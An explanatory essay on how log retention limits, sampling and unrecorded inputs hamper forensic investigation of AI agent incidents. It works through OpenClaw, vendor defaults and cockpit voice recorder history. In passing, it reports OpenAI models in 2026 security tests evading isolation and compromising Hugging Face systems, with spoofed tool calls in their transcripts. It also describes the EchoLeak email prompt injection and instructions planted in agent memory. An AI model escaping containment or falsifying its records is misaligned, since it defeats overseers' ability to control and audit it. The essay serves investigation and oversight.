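# How limited log retention constrains the investigation of AI agent incidents

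## What an investigator needs to know, and which records can tell them

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a web browser or an application programming interface (API), often over many steps without a person approving each one. The model itself only takes in data and produces output. A program called the harness builds the model's input, carries out the tool calls it finds in the output, and puts the results into the next input. A run is one agent's work on one task, from start to end. The transcript of a run contains the model's inputs and outputs, any reasoning that the harness recorded, and the tool calls and their results.

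When an agent deletes the wrong database or sends private files to a stranger, somebody has to find out what happened. With a human engineer, that usually starts with a conversation, but once an agent's session ends there is nobody to question. *Agentic process evidence*, by Kainan and Hershman (2026) of the software company JFrog, centres on this difference. Investigators of agent incidents therefore rely on logs, the files or databases where software records each event. Logs cost money to store and agent logs are full of private data, so operators limit what they keep and for how long, which restricts what an investigator can find out later.

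Much of the practical knowledge about such records comes from studying OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) read its source code, installed it on a virtual Linux machine and had it perform a series of actions. They copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. Their findings apply to one version from early 2026, and later releases may log differently.

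### Four ways to lose a record

Some logs are ring buffers, which have a fixed size. Once the log is full, each new record overwrites the oldest, so how far back the log goes depends on how busy the system has been. OpenClaw's summary of which files went into the model's instructions may similarly hold only the latest state. If so, any update after the incident overwrites the state at the time of the incident.

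An operator that samples its runs, storing one in a hundred or only those that an automatic check flagged, has no records of the rest. It chooses the sampling rule before anyone knows which run will matter.

A retention period is the time after which a rule deletes records, even if storage space remains. OpenClaw's developers hard-coded a 24-hour period for its runtime logs, which record events inside the program as they happen. The clean-up runs when the logging code starts, so someone who restarts a misbehaving agent to diagnose it may delete the log of what it did two days ago. OpenClaw also keeps a list of subagents, the helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. By default, each entry is due for removal 60 minutes after it is created.

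Finally, the software may never write the record. OpenClaw does not store the complete input it sends to the model. Some model providers offer approved customers zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) accept in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases.

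An investigator can usually look up a retention rule or a sampling rate and state what it removed. A record that nobody wrote is harder to notice, because the log looks the same whether the event went unrecorded or never happened.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has altered, removed or reordered its records since the software wrote them. It is complete if every relevant event produced a record and that record still exists. People confuse these two properties, but a log can have either without the other.

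Suppose an agent reads a support ticket, deletes a customer table, asks a manager for approval, receives it and closes the ticket. If the harness signs each record as it writes it but does not log commands sent to the database through a script, the log will contain four genuine records with valid signatures but no record of the deletion. Its integrity is intact, but it is incomplete. If the log instead contains all five records, but somebody with write access has moved the approval above the deletion, nothing is missing, but the log has lost its integrity and the deletion looks authorised.

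Kainan and Hershman, who propose signed evidence for agents' work on software, acknowledge a limit of their method. A valid signature establishes who produced a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact. Cryptography also cannot supply a record that the harness never wrote.

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write simple JSON text logs that are less protected than operating system logs, and a malicious tool can overwrite them.

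To check whether a log is complete, an investigator needs a second log, preferably one written by different software. In OpenClaw, a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has tampered with the transcript. The transcript is fairly durable because OpenClaw renames the file and leaves it on the disk when a user deletes a session. But the runtime log may be gone after a day, and then the investigator can't compare the two.

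### Questions, records and who holds them

An investigator needs to answer roughly seven questions about an agent. Few of them can be answered from a single record, and different parties hold the records.

| Question | Records that answer it | Who holds them | Common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls with arguments and results; the service's own log of each request | Harness; tool or cloud service | Effects beyond the result that the tool returned |
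| In what order? | Timestamps, call identifiers, links between records; network captures | Harness; cloud service; network operator | A common clock across machines |
| Which agent and model version? | Agent and harness identifiers; model requested and model used; log of configuration changes | Harness; model provider | The exact version that answered |
| On whose authority? | The original request; chain of delegation; approvals and refusals; identity behind each tool call | Harness; identity or cloud service | Instructions that pass between agents |
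| What did the model have in front of it? | The full input to each model call, including instructions, messages, retrieved documents, memory and tool descriptions | Harness, if it saves them; model provider, for its retention period | The assembled input itself |
| Why did it choose the act? | Reasoning text, read alongside the input | Model provider; harness, for the part that the provider returns | Unabridged reasoning |
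| Who was affected? | Service logs of data read or changed; complaints and damage reports | Tool or cloud service; victim | Harm outside the operator's own systems |

The easiest question to answer is what the agent did. OpenClaw's transcript pairs each tool call with its result through a shared identifier, and for shell commands it may add the duration and the exit code, the number with which a program signals success or failure. But a call and its result show only what the agent requested and what the tool returned, and the action may have had wider effects. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that operates a browser. A record that it clicked on a certain region of a page is of little use unless something links that region to the "approve" button. The paper also warns that the clocks of different machines may disagree,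 in which case timestamps alone do not establish the order of events.

Transcripts can also be wrong. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the incident that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. For runs like those, the log kept by the service on the receiving end is probably more reliable than the transcript.

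The model version is often hard to establish. A harness may request a model by a general name, leaving the provider to choose the dated version. The log format that Kainan and Hershman propose has separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used. Both are optional and qualified with "if known", because the harness may have no way to find out. A model can also change mid-session, and OpenClaw records such changes.

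Investigators have more trouble establishing who authorized an action when agents give work to other agents. OpenClaw stores a subagent's instructions under the label "user", although the parent agent wrote them. Anyone who reads only the subagent's transcript would conclude that a person had requested the action. To correct this mistake, the investigator needs the parent's transcript and the identifiers that link the two. Pustozerova and colleagues also want records of each tool call to show whether the agent was using a person's permissions or its own identity.

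The model's input is probably the most valuable thing for an investigator to know, and the worst recorded. The input to one model call can combine the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, notes from the agent's memory, documents that the harness has just fetched and descriptions of the available tools. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they vanish, with the memory of the chips that run the model first and this assembled input second. Unless something logs the input, it usually disappears when the request ends.

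Investigators can partly reconstruct what the model was working from. When an OpenClaw agent reads or edits a file, the transcript records the content, so investigators can recover some earlier versions of its memory files. This doesn't work where a person edited a file directly. In long sessions, the harness also replaces older conversation with a summary, and the model works from that summary from then on. The transcript marks where this happened. The runtime log may list the tools presented to the model at the start of a run, which helps establish what the agent could have done, but that log is subject to the 24-hour retention limit.

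To learn why the model chose an action, an investigator can consult its written reasoning, but the harness can record only what the provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert found that the providers of current flagship models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries, along with the reasoning in an encrypted form that the investigator cannot read. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative. Even the full reasoning would not establish why the model acted because, as Ezell and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. The reasoning is good evidence of what the model was attending to, but weaker evidence of what caused the action.

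The people affected may appear in none of the operator's logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were service faults, not harmful acts by agents, so the figure does not apply directly to agent incidents, but it gives some idea of how much automated monitoring misses.

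Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which the records needed for an investigation are split between two companies. A financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm holds the prompts, the tool calls, the results of its policy checks and the document store that the harness retrieves from. It can show that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. The model provider holds the model and its training data, and only the provider can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the two companies hand over, and later learns that the provider has already updated the model.

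The case is invented and tidier than a real one would be, but the pattern it shows seems right. The evidence nearest the harm disappears fastest and survives only if someone was already logging it. The company furthest from the victim usually holds the evidence that lasts longest.

### What the 2025 and 2026 proposals would keep

Ezell and colleagues based their list on the possible causes of an incident. An incident may come from the system (training, developer's instructions, harness code), from its context (an unclear task, a faulty tool, a web page with hostile text) or from an error in the agent's handling of the task, such as overlooking or misreading a message. User prompts and outside content help to test whether the context was a cause, and logs of the harness's components help to test whether the system was. The reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such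 as timestamps and identifiers, all found in the activity logs, help to test all three explanations.

Their recommendation is that developers and deployers store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. They would add:

- the exact model and system version, with settings such as the random seed and the temperature (both of which affect how the model picks its words);
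- a change log for each new version, covering training data and harness code;
- for each tool, what the agent attempted, what came back, how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after, for instance the contents of a shopping cart.

Some of what an investigator needs to know is not in any transcript. An agent that operates a browser may leave screenshots of every page but no record of a data policy that the user accepted in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues also distinguish what an operator keeps from what it discloses. An incident report can include redacted extracts while the operator keeps the full log available to investigators on request.

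They test the scheme on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories described the attack but did not include the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning or the change log for Microsoft's defences. Without those records, an outsider cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway.

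The 2026 papers mostly add to this list rather than dispute it. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, concentrate on attacks against agents. They describe the 2025 framework as covering incidents unrelated to security, which is a little unfair because its worked case, EchoLeak, is a security vulnerability. Their most important additions concern the model's input and memory. The 2025 paper already included complete inputs, but Pustozerova and colleagues want the full context across the agent's whole path to the incident, kept in tamper-proof storage, because manipulated text may disappear before anyone looks.

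For memory, they want a record of every read and every write, because months can pass between cause and effect. An instruction that an attacker plants in an agent's notes in March may do nothing until June, and a transcript of the June run would show the agent consulting its own notes. For a versioned data source that the agent cannot change, recording the version number is enough. Otherwise, the operator should keep the content itself.

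Several items on their list pair a feature of the design with what happened: the autonomy allowed and the autonomy exercised, the tools available and the tools used, the planned arrangement of agents and the agents that ran. An operator can reconstruct the design from documents, but only records made at the time can show what happened. The list also includes authentication tokens, the strings that give access to a service, and a log full of working tokens is itself a security problem. Logging an identifier or a cryptographic digest of each token instead would tie an action to a credential without storing the credential.

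Other papers add records of what surrounds the run. Sidhu and colleagues ask for a timestamped history of model updates, changes to safety filters and tool access, deployment approvals, and organisational changes such as a new oversight procedure. For detected incidents, they also ask for indicators of how many people or systems were affected, how often, for how long and how badly. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* lists permission checks, credential use, the installation of add-on skills, and the messages that the harness accepted and rejected. Rejections are easy to leave out because nothing happened, but they help distinguish an agent that found another route after a refusal from one that was never refused.

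Kainan and Hershman add the link from a session to its result. Investigators tend to start from the damage, such as a faulty change to a program, and need to find the session that caused it. If the transcripts don't include what each session produced, investigators have to search by date. JFrog has a commercial interest here, and the paper describes a design but doesn't report any use of it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, configuration and retrieved data that produced it. With it, an outside investigator would no longer have to assume that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm. Such attestation does not exist yet, and only model providers could supply it.

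None of these papers reports testing its list on a body of real investigations, so nobody knows which items would matter most. The OpenClaw harness gives a rough idea of how far current practice is from these lists. It keeps messages, tool calls and their results, model changes, and handoffs to subagents. It does not keep the model's full input, the tool descriptions as the model received them, or a history of people's edits to its memory files. These omissions include the item most emphasized in the 2026 proposals.

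### Why a rerun cannot stand in for the record

Giving an agent the same task again and watching what it does is a poor substitute for a lost log, because of the model, the agent's environment and the provider's release schedule.

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software that runs it normally draws one at random. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which removes the deliberate randomness. Even then, a hosted model can produce different outputs from the same input. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding and to the grouping of requests on shared hardware. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the sum. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. In a hosted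 model, that order can depend on how many other customers' requests are in the same batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is chosen, and all later text depends on that choice. Some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting at all.

A rerun is less likely to match a long run than a short one, because each step is another chance to diverge. If a rerun had a 99% chance of taking the same action at each step, independently of the others, it would have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of matching a full 100-step run and about a 5% chance of matching a 300-step run. The 99% is only an illustration and real steps are not independent, so these figures show the trend rather than actual rates.

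The agent's environment also changes. *Chronicle* (2026) points out that tools read outside data that has changed since the incident, and that retries and routing alter how many times a step runs. Often the incident itself caused the change. For example, an agent that deleted a table cannot delete it again in a rerun until the table is restored. Restoring the earlier state requires backups from the right moment, and rerunning the agent against live systems risks repeating the harm. The provider may also have updated the model without notice or retired it, and a version number in the log does not restore access to the original.

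The seeds and temperature settings on the 2025 list are therefore less useful than they look, at least for anyone who rents a model. They are more useful to operators who run their own. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model replays exactly when it handles one stream of requests with a fixed seed.

A different technique, also called replay, does reproduce runs made with hosted models, and it makes no new model calls. The software reruns the harness code and, whenever the code sends a request to the model or a tool, returns the response from the log. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the replay software matches each request to a recorded one by comparing their digests. *Chronicle* tested the approach on six recorded failures, and full replay reproduced each run identically across 20 repetitions. The sample is small, but the design nearly guarantees this result.

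*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets four conditions for this guarantee. The task, code and configuration must stay fixed. The harness must behave deterministically when given the same state and answers. The recording must include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run's state. The replay software must also check that it returns each recorded answer to the right request and at the right position. The third condition is the same as completeness. If a retention rule has deleted one tool result from the middle of a run, replay can't continue past that point without guessing the result or making a fresh call.

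Reruns are useful for measuring how often an agent behaves in a certain way. If it repeats the harmful act in 40 of 100 attempts under similar conditions, the act was not a fluke, and a fix that lowers that number is having an effect. Reruns cannot establish whether the agent did it on the day in question. Failure to reproduce the act also proves less than people tend to assume. An act that never appears in 300 independent reruns could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, have a true rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, an agent that performs thousands of runs a day would produce it dozens of times a day.

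## Working out how far back each log reaches

A rerun cannot replace lost records, so an investigator has to find out which records still exist. A log's reach is how far back its surviving records go at a given moment. The reach can change from day to day even if nobody changes the settings, though for many logs an operator can estimate it in advance.

### Limits by size, age and number

Once a ring buffer is full, each new record replaces the oldest one. In a buffer with room for five records, record 6 replaces record 1, record 7 replaces record 2, and so on. If the software numbers its records, an investigator who finds that the oldest is number 3 can tell that two are gone. Without numbers, a full ring buffer looks much like a log started recently.

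Other software gets a similar effect with ordinary files by deleting the oldest material when the total size passes a cap. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional cap on its history file. When the file outgrows the cap, Codex drops the oldest entries, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*.

The retention periods described earlier are age limits. Logs can also be limited by the number of sessions, files or rows, regardless of their age or size. Google's *Session management* describes both kinds of limit for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. One sample configuration keeps sessions for 30 days, but no more than 50 of them. Under those settings, a developer who starts ten sessions a day would have five days of history rather than 30.

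When a log has several limits, the one that takes effect first determines how far back it reaches. OpenClaw keeps the history of a scheduled job's finished runs for seven days, up to 2,000 rows. At one row per run, a job that runs every five minutes produces 2,016 rows in a week, so the two limits nearly coincide. A job that runs every minute fills the 2,000 rows in about 33 hours. An hourly job produces only 168 rows in a week, so the seven-day limit applies first.

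Programs don't always delete strictly by age, either. When stored sessions exceed their disk budget, OpenClaw first removes the archives of reset or deleted sessions, then the oldest inactive sessions. It also protects some sessions from clean-up, even if that leaves it over the budget. An older session may therefore outlast a newer one.

### The reach formula

For a log with a size limit, reach follows from three numbers:

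reach = capacity / (records per second × bytes per record)

Suppose 200 agents each write 30 records a minute, the average record takes 4 KB, and the operator has set aside 500 GB for the log. Together they write 6,000 records a minute, or 100 a second. At 4 KB each, that is 400 KB a second, or 34.6 GB a day. At that rate, 500 GB holds 14.5 days of records, so the log reaches back 14.5 days.

All three numbers can change over time. If the company doubles its agents to 400, the reach falls to 7.2 days even if nobody changes a log setting.

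Record size is probably the easiest factor to underestimate. Under the 2025 and 2026 proposals for agent logs, operators would keep the complete input to every model call, and each input usually repeats the conversation so far. If every step adds 4 KB, the input at step 100 is 400 KB, and the inputs of a 100-step run add up to 20.2 MB. A log that stored only the new text at each step would need 400 KB for the same run, about a fiftieth as much. If all 200 agents did runs of that length and logged every input in full, the log's reach would shrink from 14.5 days to about 7 hours. A harness can avoid most of this extra storage by storing each piece of text once and recording which pieces went into each input.

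The formula also assumes that agents work at a steady rate, which they rarely do. Suppose the 200 agents triple their output for a few days because of a product launch, or because some of them are stuck retrying a failed step. Each day of the surge adds one day of records at the recent end of the log and removes three ordinary days at the old end. The log's reach therefore shrinks by two days per day, to 12.5 days after the first day and 10.5 after the second. If the surge lasts 4.8 days, the log no longer holds anything from before it began.

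A monthly average hides how much the reach shrinks during busy spells. With 25 ordinary days and five busy ones, the agents write an average of 46.1 GB a day, which suggests a reach of nearly 11 days. At the end of the busy spell, the log actually reaches back only 4.8 days. Investigators may need a longer record at that point, because the extra entries may come from a malfunctioning agent or a deliberate flood. Operators should plan with the highest rate they expect. Under an age limit, by contrast, the reach stays constant and disk use varies, at least until the disk is full.

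### What a measurement of the macOS log found

Anyone with access to a running log can check how far back it goes. The Eclectic Light Company's *How long does the log keep entries?* (2026) reports such a check on the macOS Unified log, which collects messages from many parts of the operating system. That log would be an obvious second source of evidence about an agent that had run on a Mac. ChatGPT had suggested that some of its entries last more than a month, perhaps a year.

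macOS keeps most log entries in 50 to 55 files and removes the oldest files to hold the total at just over 500 MB. On 10 March 2026, on a Mac mini that ran mostly in the daytime, the oldest of these files dated from 7 March. The full record therefore reached back three days. The Eclectic Light Company thinks more than five days unlikely on most Macs, and less than 12 hours possible.

A separate group of files, which includes errors and faults, went back to 9 February. The oldest entries a search could retrieve from these files were from 11 February, and the next were from 24 February. The age of the oldest record is therefore a poor measure of how far back a log reaches. An investigator needs the date from which the log is continuous, because a missing entry before that date does not show whether the event happened.

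Many entries lasted less than ten minutes. macOS writes them to memory first and then saves most of them to disk. For a three-second sample from a busy period, a search made within a minute returned 22,783 entries, but only 82% of them remained five minutes later. macOS was saving about 6,100 entries a second to disk and keeping another 1,700 a second, roughly 22% of the total, only in memory.

That rate of 6,100 is too high to use in the reach formula. Even if the Mac was on for only eight hours a day, three days of logging at that rate would leave about one byte of disk space per entry, which is far too little. The sample must have been taken during a burst well above the usual rate. If an entry takes 50 bytes (a figure chosen for illustration), a burst like that would fill the whole allowance in about half an hour.

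### The cockpit voice recorder

Aviation has a long, well-documented history of losing evidence to ring buffers. A cockpit voice recorder captures the crew's conversation, radio traffic and sounds such as stall warnings. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes, and until recently US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules required only the last two hours. As the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains, the recorder runs from when the aircraft powers up until the power fails or someone switches it off. When it reaches its limit, it records over the oldest sound.

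A crash that cuts the electrical power also stops the recorder, which preserves the previous two hours. After a less serious event, the recorder keeps running while the aircraft lands, taxis to the gate and perhaps takes off again. The two-hour loop therefore tended to preserve evidence of disasters but not of near misses. Evidence can be lost in the same way when an agent keeps working after a harmful act, because new log entries can replace the record of that act.

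In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus A320 approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to about 100 feet and flew over two of the four airliners waiting there before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the audio of the approach. The investigators identified several safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of how the two pilots made their decisions or what they thought they were seeing.

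A log has to reach back far enough to cover both detection delay, which is the time from the first relevant act to the start of an investigation, and the time it then takes to stop the log or copy it. When an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 lost a panel in mid-flight in January 2024, everyone on board knew at once. But Carrier Management (2024) reported that nobody retrieved the recording within two hours, and the recorder erased it.

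In a 2018 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, listed 14 events since 2003 in which the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the relevant sound. By January 2024 the board had counted at least 14 more, including seven runway close calls in early 2023 (Associated Press, 2024). *A Boost for CVRs* (Werfelman, 2018) gives a higher figure of nearly three dozen for the earlier period, probably because it includes a second list in the 2018 report, of events after which the aircraft kept operating for more than two hours.

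A 2015 European regulation required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built from 2021. In 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, adopted a similar standard for large commercial aircraft. The NTSB recommended the same for the United States in 2018. Congress passed a requirement in May 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule in February 2026.

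The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice of 10 August 2026, sets out the current law. Airline aircraft, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more seats, need a 25-hour recorder if built on or after 16 May 2025. Heavy aircraft with fewer seats need one if built from 2 February 2027, and lighter ones if built from 2 February 2029, provided they have to carry a recorder at all. Existing airliners must have one by 16 May 2030, a deadline that the 2024 Act sets directly, without the need for a further rule. The NTSB's *Recommendations Spotlight Archive* describes aircraft already in service as exempt unless their owners upgrade voluntarily, which is correct for the FAA's rule but not for existing airliners under the Act. Most aircraft in service still have two-hour recorders.

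The FAA estimated that fitting a new aircraft with a 25-hour recorder instead of a two-hour one would add between almost nothing and $5,209 to the cost. The owner of an existing aircraft has to buy a new unit for about $25,000, which would total $582 million across a fleet of 23,273. Adding disk space for an agent's log is easier than refitting an airliner, but neither change recovers data that has already been lost.

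### Current defaults

If an operator has never set a retention period, the vendor's default applies. In official documentation, mostly from 2026, the most common default for records of model inputs and outputs is 30 days. Some of the logs an investigator would most want are off by default.

Model providers keep records for several purposes. By default, OpenAI generates abuse monitoring logs for most API traffic, and these may contain prompts and responses. OpenAI keeps them to enforce its own policies, so an outside investigator would probably need the company's help to see them. It also stores data that some API features need to work, and that data can last until the customer deletes it. But when an agent runs commands in a container on OpenAI's servers, the container's files disappear when it expires. The investigator may then have the agent's description of a script it wrote but not the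 script itself. OpenAI also offers enterprise customers a compliance log platform, which keeps logs for 30 days. It advises customers who want to keep them longer to download them continuously.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires longer retention. Anthropic has offered eligible customers a temporary exception with zero data retention, a disputed practice. Retention periods can be much shorter for single features. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* gives a period of seven days for session data from Google's Deep Research agent.

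Coding agents also write transcripts on the user's own machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deletes these after 30 days by default, and a user can shorten that to one day or turn transcripts off. Transcripts of sessions started in Claude's desktop app are kept indefinitely unless an organisation's settings impose a limit, so two sessions on the same laptop may have very different lifetimes. For commercial customers, Anthropic's *Data usage* also gives a 30-day retention period for the copy on the company's servers. Investigators can use that copy if the laptop is lost, but it doesn't help an investigation that starts late, because both copies expire at about the same time.

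Some users learned of the default retention period only after their history had gone. *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* (dev.ua, July 2026) reported that the clean-up runs each time the program starts. An investigator who opens Claude Code to look for an old session could therefore delete it. The short period is better explained by the risk of exposing secrets than by disk space. The transcripts are plain text and include any password or key that passed through a tool, and Anthropic recommends a shorter period to users who worry about this. They also take up little space. The programmer Willison (2025), who called the default "nasty", had only 379 MB of them.

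Codex keeps transcripts on disk until the user deletes the files by hand. Vaughan's (2026) *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* notes that archiving a session only hides it from the list. Gemini CLI now cleans up sessions automatically by default, but Google's launch announcement for session history, *Pick up exactly where you left off with Session Management*, described this as something users could enable. Anyone still relying on the announcement would expect to find sessions that no longer exist. When Gemini CLI deletes a session, it also deletes the session's tool outputs and activity logs.

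The version of OpenClaw studied earlier in 2026 kept transcripts in text files, but the release documented in September keeps them in a database. Isolated scheduled runs are the least likely to have a person watching, and by default OpenClaw keeps their sessions for 24 hours.

Tracing services collect a timed record of each step in a program, mainly for debugging. Codex can send its events to one through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data, but OpenAI leaves the export off by default. If a user turns it on, Codex redacts the user's prompts unless configured not to, and it sends only a snippet of each tool result. Whoever runs the receiving service decides how long to keep those events.

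Cloud companies distinguish administrative actions from the use of data. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) document *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a log that is on for every AWS account and covers management events, such as creating or deleting a virtual server. The log does not show data events, such as reading a stored file. AWS explains elsewhere that customers have to configure a separate trail to record those. The default log would therefore show that an agent deleted an entire storage bucket, but not that it deleted the files in the bucket one by one.

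Google Cloud makes a similar division. It keeps records of administrators' activity for 400 days, and customers cannot change that period. It keeps logs of data access for 30 days by default, but customers must first turn them on. The study-guide publisher Tutorials Dojo attributes this requirement to the logs' size. This can make agent incidents harder to investigate, because an agent can leak data by reading it and sending it somewhere, without changing any configuration.

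Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for renting models, can log the full input and output of each call, which would be excellent evidence. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, this logging is off until the customer enables it, and even then it does not capture calls made through some endpoints. Inputs above 100 KB also need a separate storage bucket, which the customer may not have set up, and long agent runs are the most likely to produce inputs that large.

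GitHub keeps most events in an enterprise's audit log for months, but it keeps Git events for only a week. Git events include pushes, which upload changed code and matter most when a coding agent has done damage. These figures date from April 2024 and may have changed. If a company hosts GitHub on its own servers, the owner can set the retention period, according to GitHub's *Configuring the audit log for your enterprise*.

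| Log | On by default? | Default period | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API: abuse monitoring | Yes, for most uses | Up to 30 days | 23 Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI API: stored responses (Responses API) | Yes | At least 30 days | 23 Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI API: stored agents and conversations | Yes, where used | Until deleted | 23 Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic: prompts and outputs, most capable models | Yes | At least 30 days | 24 Nov 2026 |
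| Claude Code: local transcripts (Anthropic) | Yes | 30 days | 16 Oct 2026 |
| Codex: local transcripts (Vaughan) | Yes | Until removed by hand | 5 June 2026 |
| Codex: export to a tracing service (OpenAI) | No | Set by the receiving service | 26 May 2026 |
| Gemini CLI: local sessions (Google) | Yes | 30 days, any number | 25 June 2026 |
| OpenClaw: isolated scheduled-run sessions | Yes | 24 hours | 10 Sept 2026 |
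| OpenClaw: history of scheduled jobs | Yes | 7 days, at most 2,000 rows | 10 Sept 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock: model inputs and outputs (AWS) | No | Until the customer deletes the logging configuration | 2 Sept 2026 |
| CloudTrail: management events (AWS) | Yes | 90 days | 24 Aug 2026 |
| Google Cloud: administrators' activity | Yes | 400 days, fixed | 15 Aug 2026 |
| Google Cloud: access to data | No | 30 days | 15 Aug 2026 |
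| Google Cloud: application logs | Yes | 30 days | 15 Aug 2026 |
| GitHub enterprise: audit log | Yes | 180 days | April 2024 |
| GitHub enterprise: Git events | Yes | 7 days | April 2024 |

These are vendors' defaults, and an operator's settings may differ. An empty search result also doesn't prove that the records are gone. GitHub shows only the last three months unless the user specifies an earlier date. A CloudTrail search covers one account and one region at a time, and the standard view of Google Cloud's default log store leaves out records of data access.

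### The shortest log sets the limit

When a question needs several logs, investigators can answer it only as far back as the shortest-lived log reaches. Suppose someone discovers after three weeks that a coding agent has put a harmful change into a company's software. The transcript on the developer's laptop is kept for 30 days, so it still shows the agent pushing the change. But GitHub kept its record of the push for only seven days, so the investigator can't use it to confirm which account made the push.

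The company with 200 agents would have the reverse problem. If an agent deletes a virtual server on AWS and nobody investigates for 20 days, CloudTrail still shows which identity deleted it and when. But the company's own log reaches back only 14.5 days, so the instructions and tool calls that led to the deletion are gone. After a rush like the one described earlier, they would have been gone within five days.

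When either of two logs would answer the question, the investigator can use the one that reaches back further. Suppose the company's model provider keeps the same prompts and outputs for 30 days and is willing to share them. The investigator then needs CloudTrail, which covers 90 days, and either the company's own log, which covers 14.5 days, or the provider's. The reach is the smaller of 90 and the larger of 14.5 and 30, which is 30 days if the provider cooperates.

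A log that is turned off holds no past events, so investigators cannot answer any question that depends on it. If the harness does not save the model's input and the operator has left Bedrock's logging off, they cannot determine what input the model received, even an hour ago. Turning the log on captures only what happens from then on. AWS similarly warns that when CloudTrail adds a new type of event, a full 90-day record takes 90 days to build up.

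A company can easily spend money extending the wrong log. If the company with 200 agents kept its CloudTrail records for a year instead of 90 days, it would still lose the reason for a deletion after 14.5 days. Doubling the 500 GB of storage would extend that to 29 days.

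## Choosing what to sample and what to keep whole

A log also covers a longer period if the operator stores less in it. If the company with 200 agents stored one run in ten, its 500 GB would cover about 145 days instead of 14.5. But there would be only a one in ten chance that the log held anything about a given incident.

Most of what engineers know about sampling comes from web services, where one request may pass through dozens of programs on different machines. The records of one request make up a trace, the counterpart of an agent's transcript. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* distinguishes two ways to choose which traces to keep. In head sampling, the software decides when the request arrives, usually at random and at a fixed rate. In tail sampling, it decides after most of the records are in, based on their contents. Software can also sample each record separately, regardless of trace, which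 is by far the worst choice for an investigator.

### The odds of keeping one incident

Suppose an agent reads a web page, copies an instruction from it into its notes, looks up a password, logs in to a database and deletes a table. These actions produce five records. If the software keeps each record with probability 0.1, independently of the others, all five survive with probability 0.1^5, or 0.00001. There is a 59% chance that none survives and a 33% chance that exactly one does. An investigator who finds only the login can't tell it from an innocent one. To have a 90% chance of keeping all five, the software would have to keep 98% of all records, which saves almost no space.

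If the software instead keeps or drops whole runs at the same rate, the chain survives with probability 0.1, which is ten thousand times more likely for the same storage. This works only if every program involved keeps or drops the same runs, so head samplers set a flag at the start and pass it along with the request. A harness that starts subagents needs a similar flag. Without one, the parent's transcript and the subagent's would both survive only one time in a hundred. The flag doesn't help when an agent follows an instruction that an attacker planted in its memory months earlier, because nothing links the two runs at the time of sampling.

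With 10% sampling, the chance that the log holds at least one of n similar incidents is 1 − 0.9^n, which first passes 90% at 22 incidents.

| Share of runs kept | Incidents needed for a 50% chance of keeping one | Incidents needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 |

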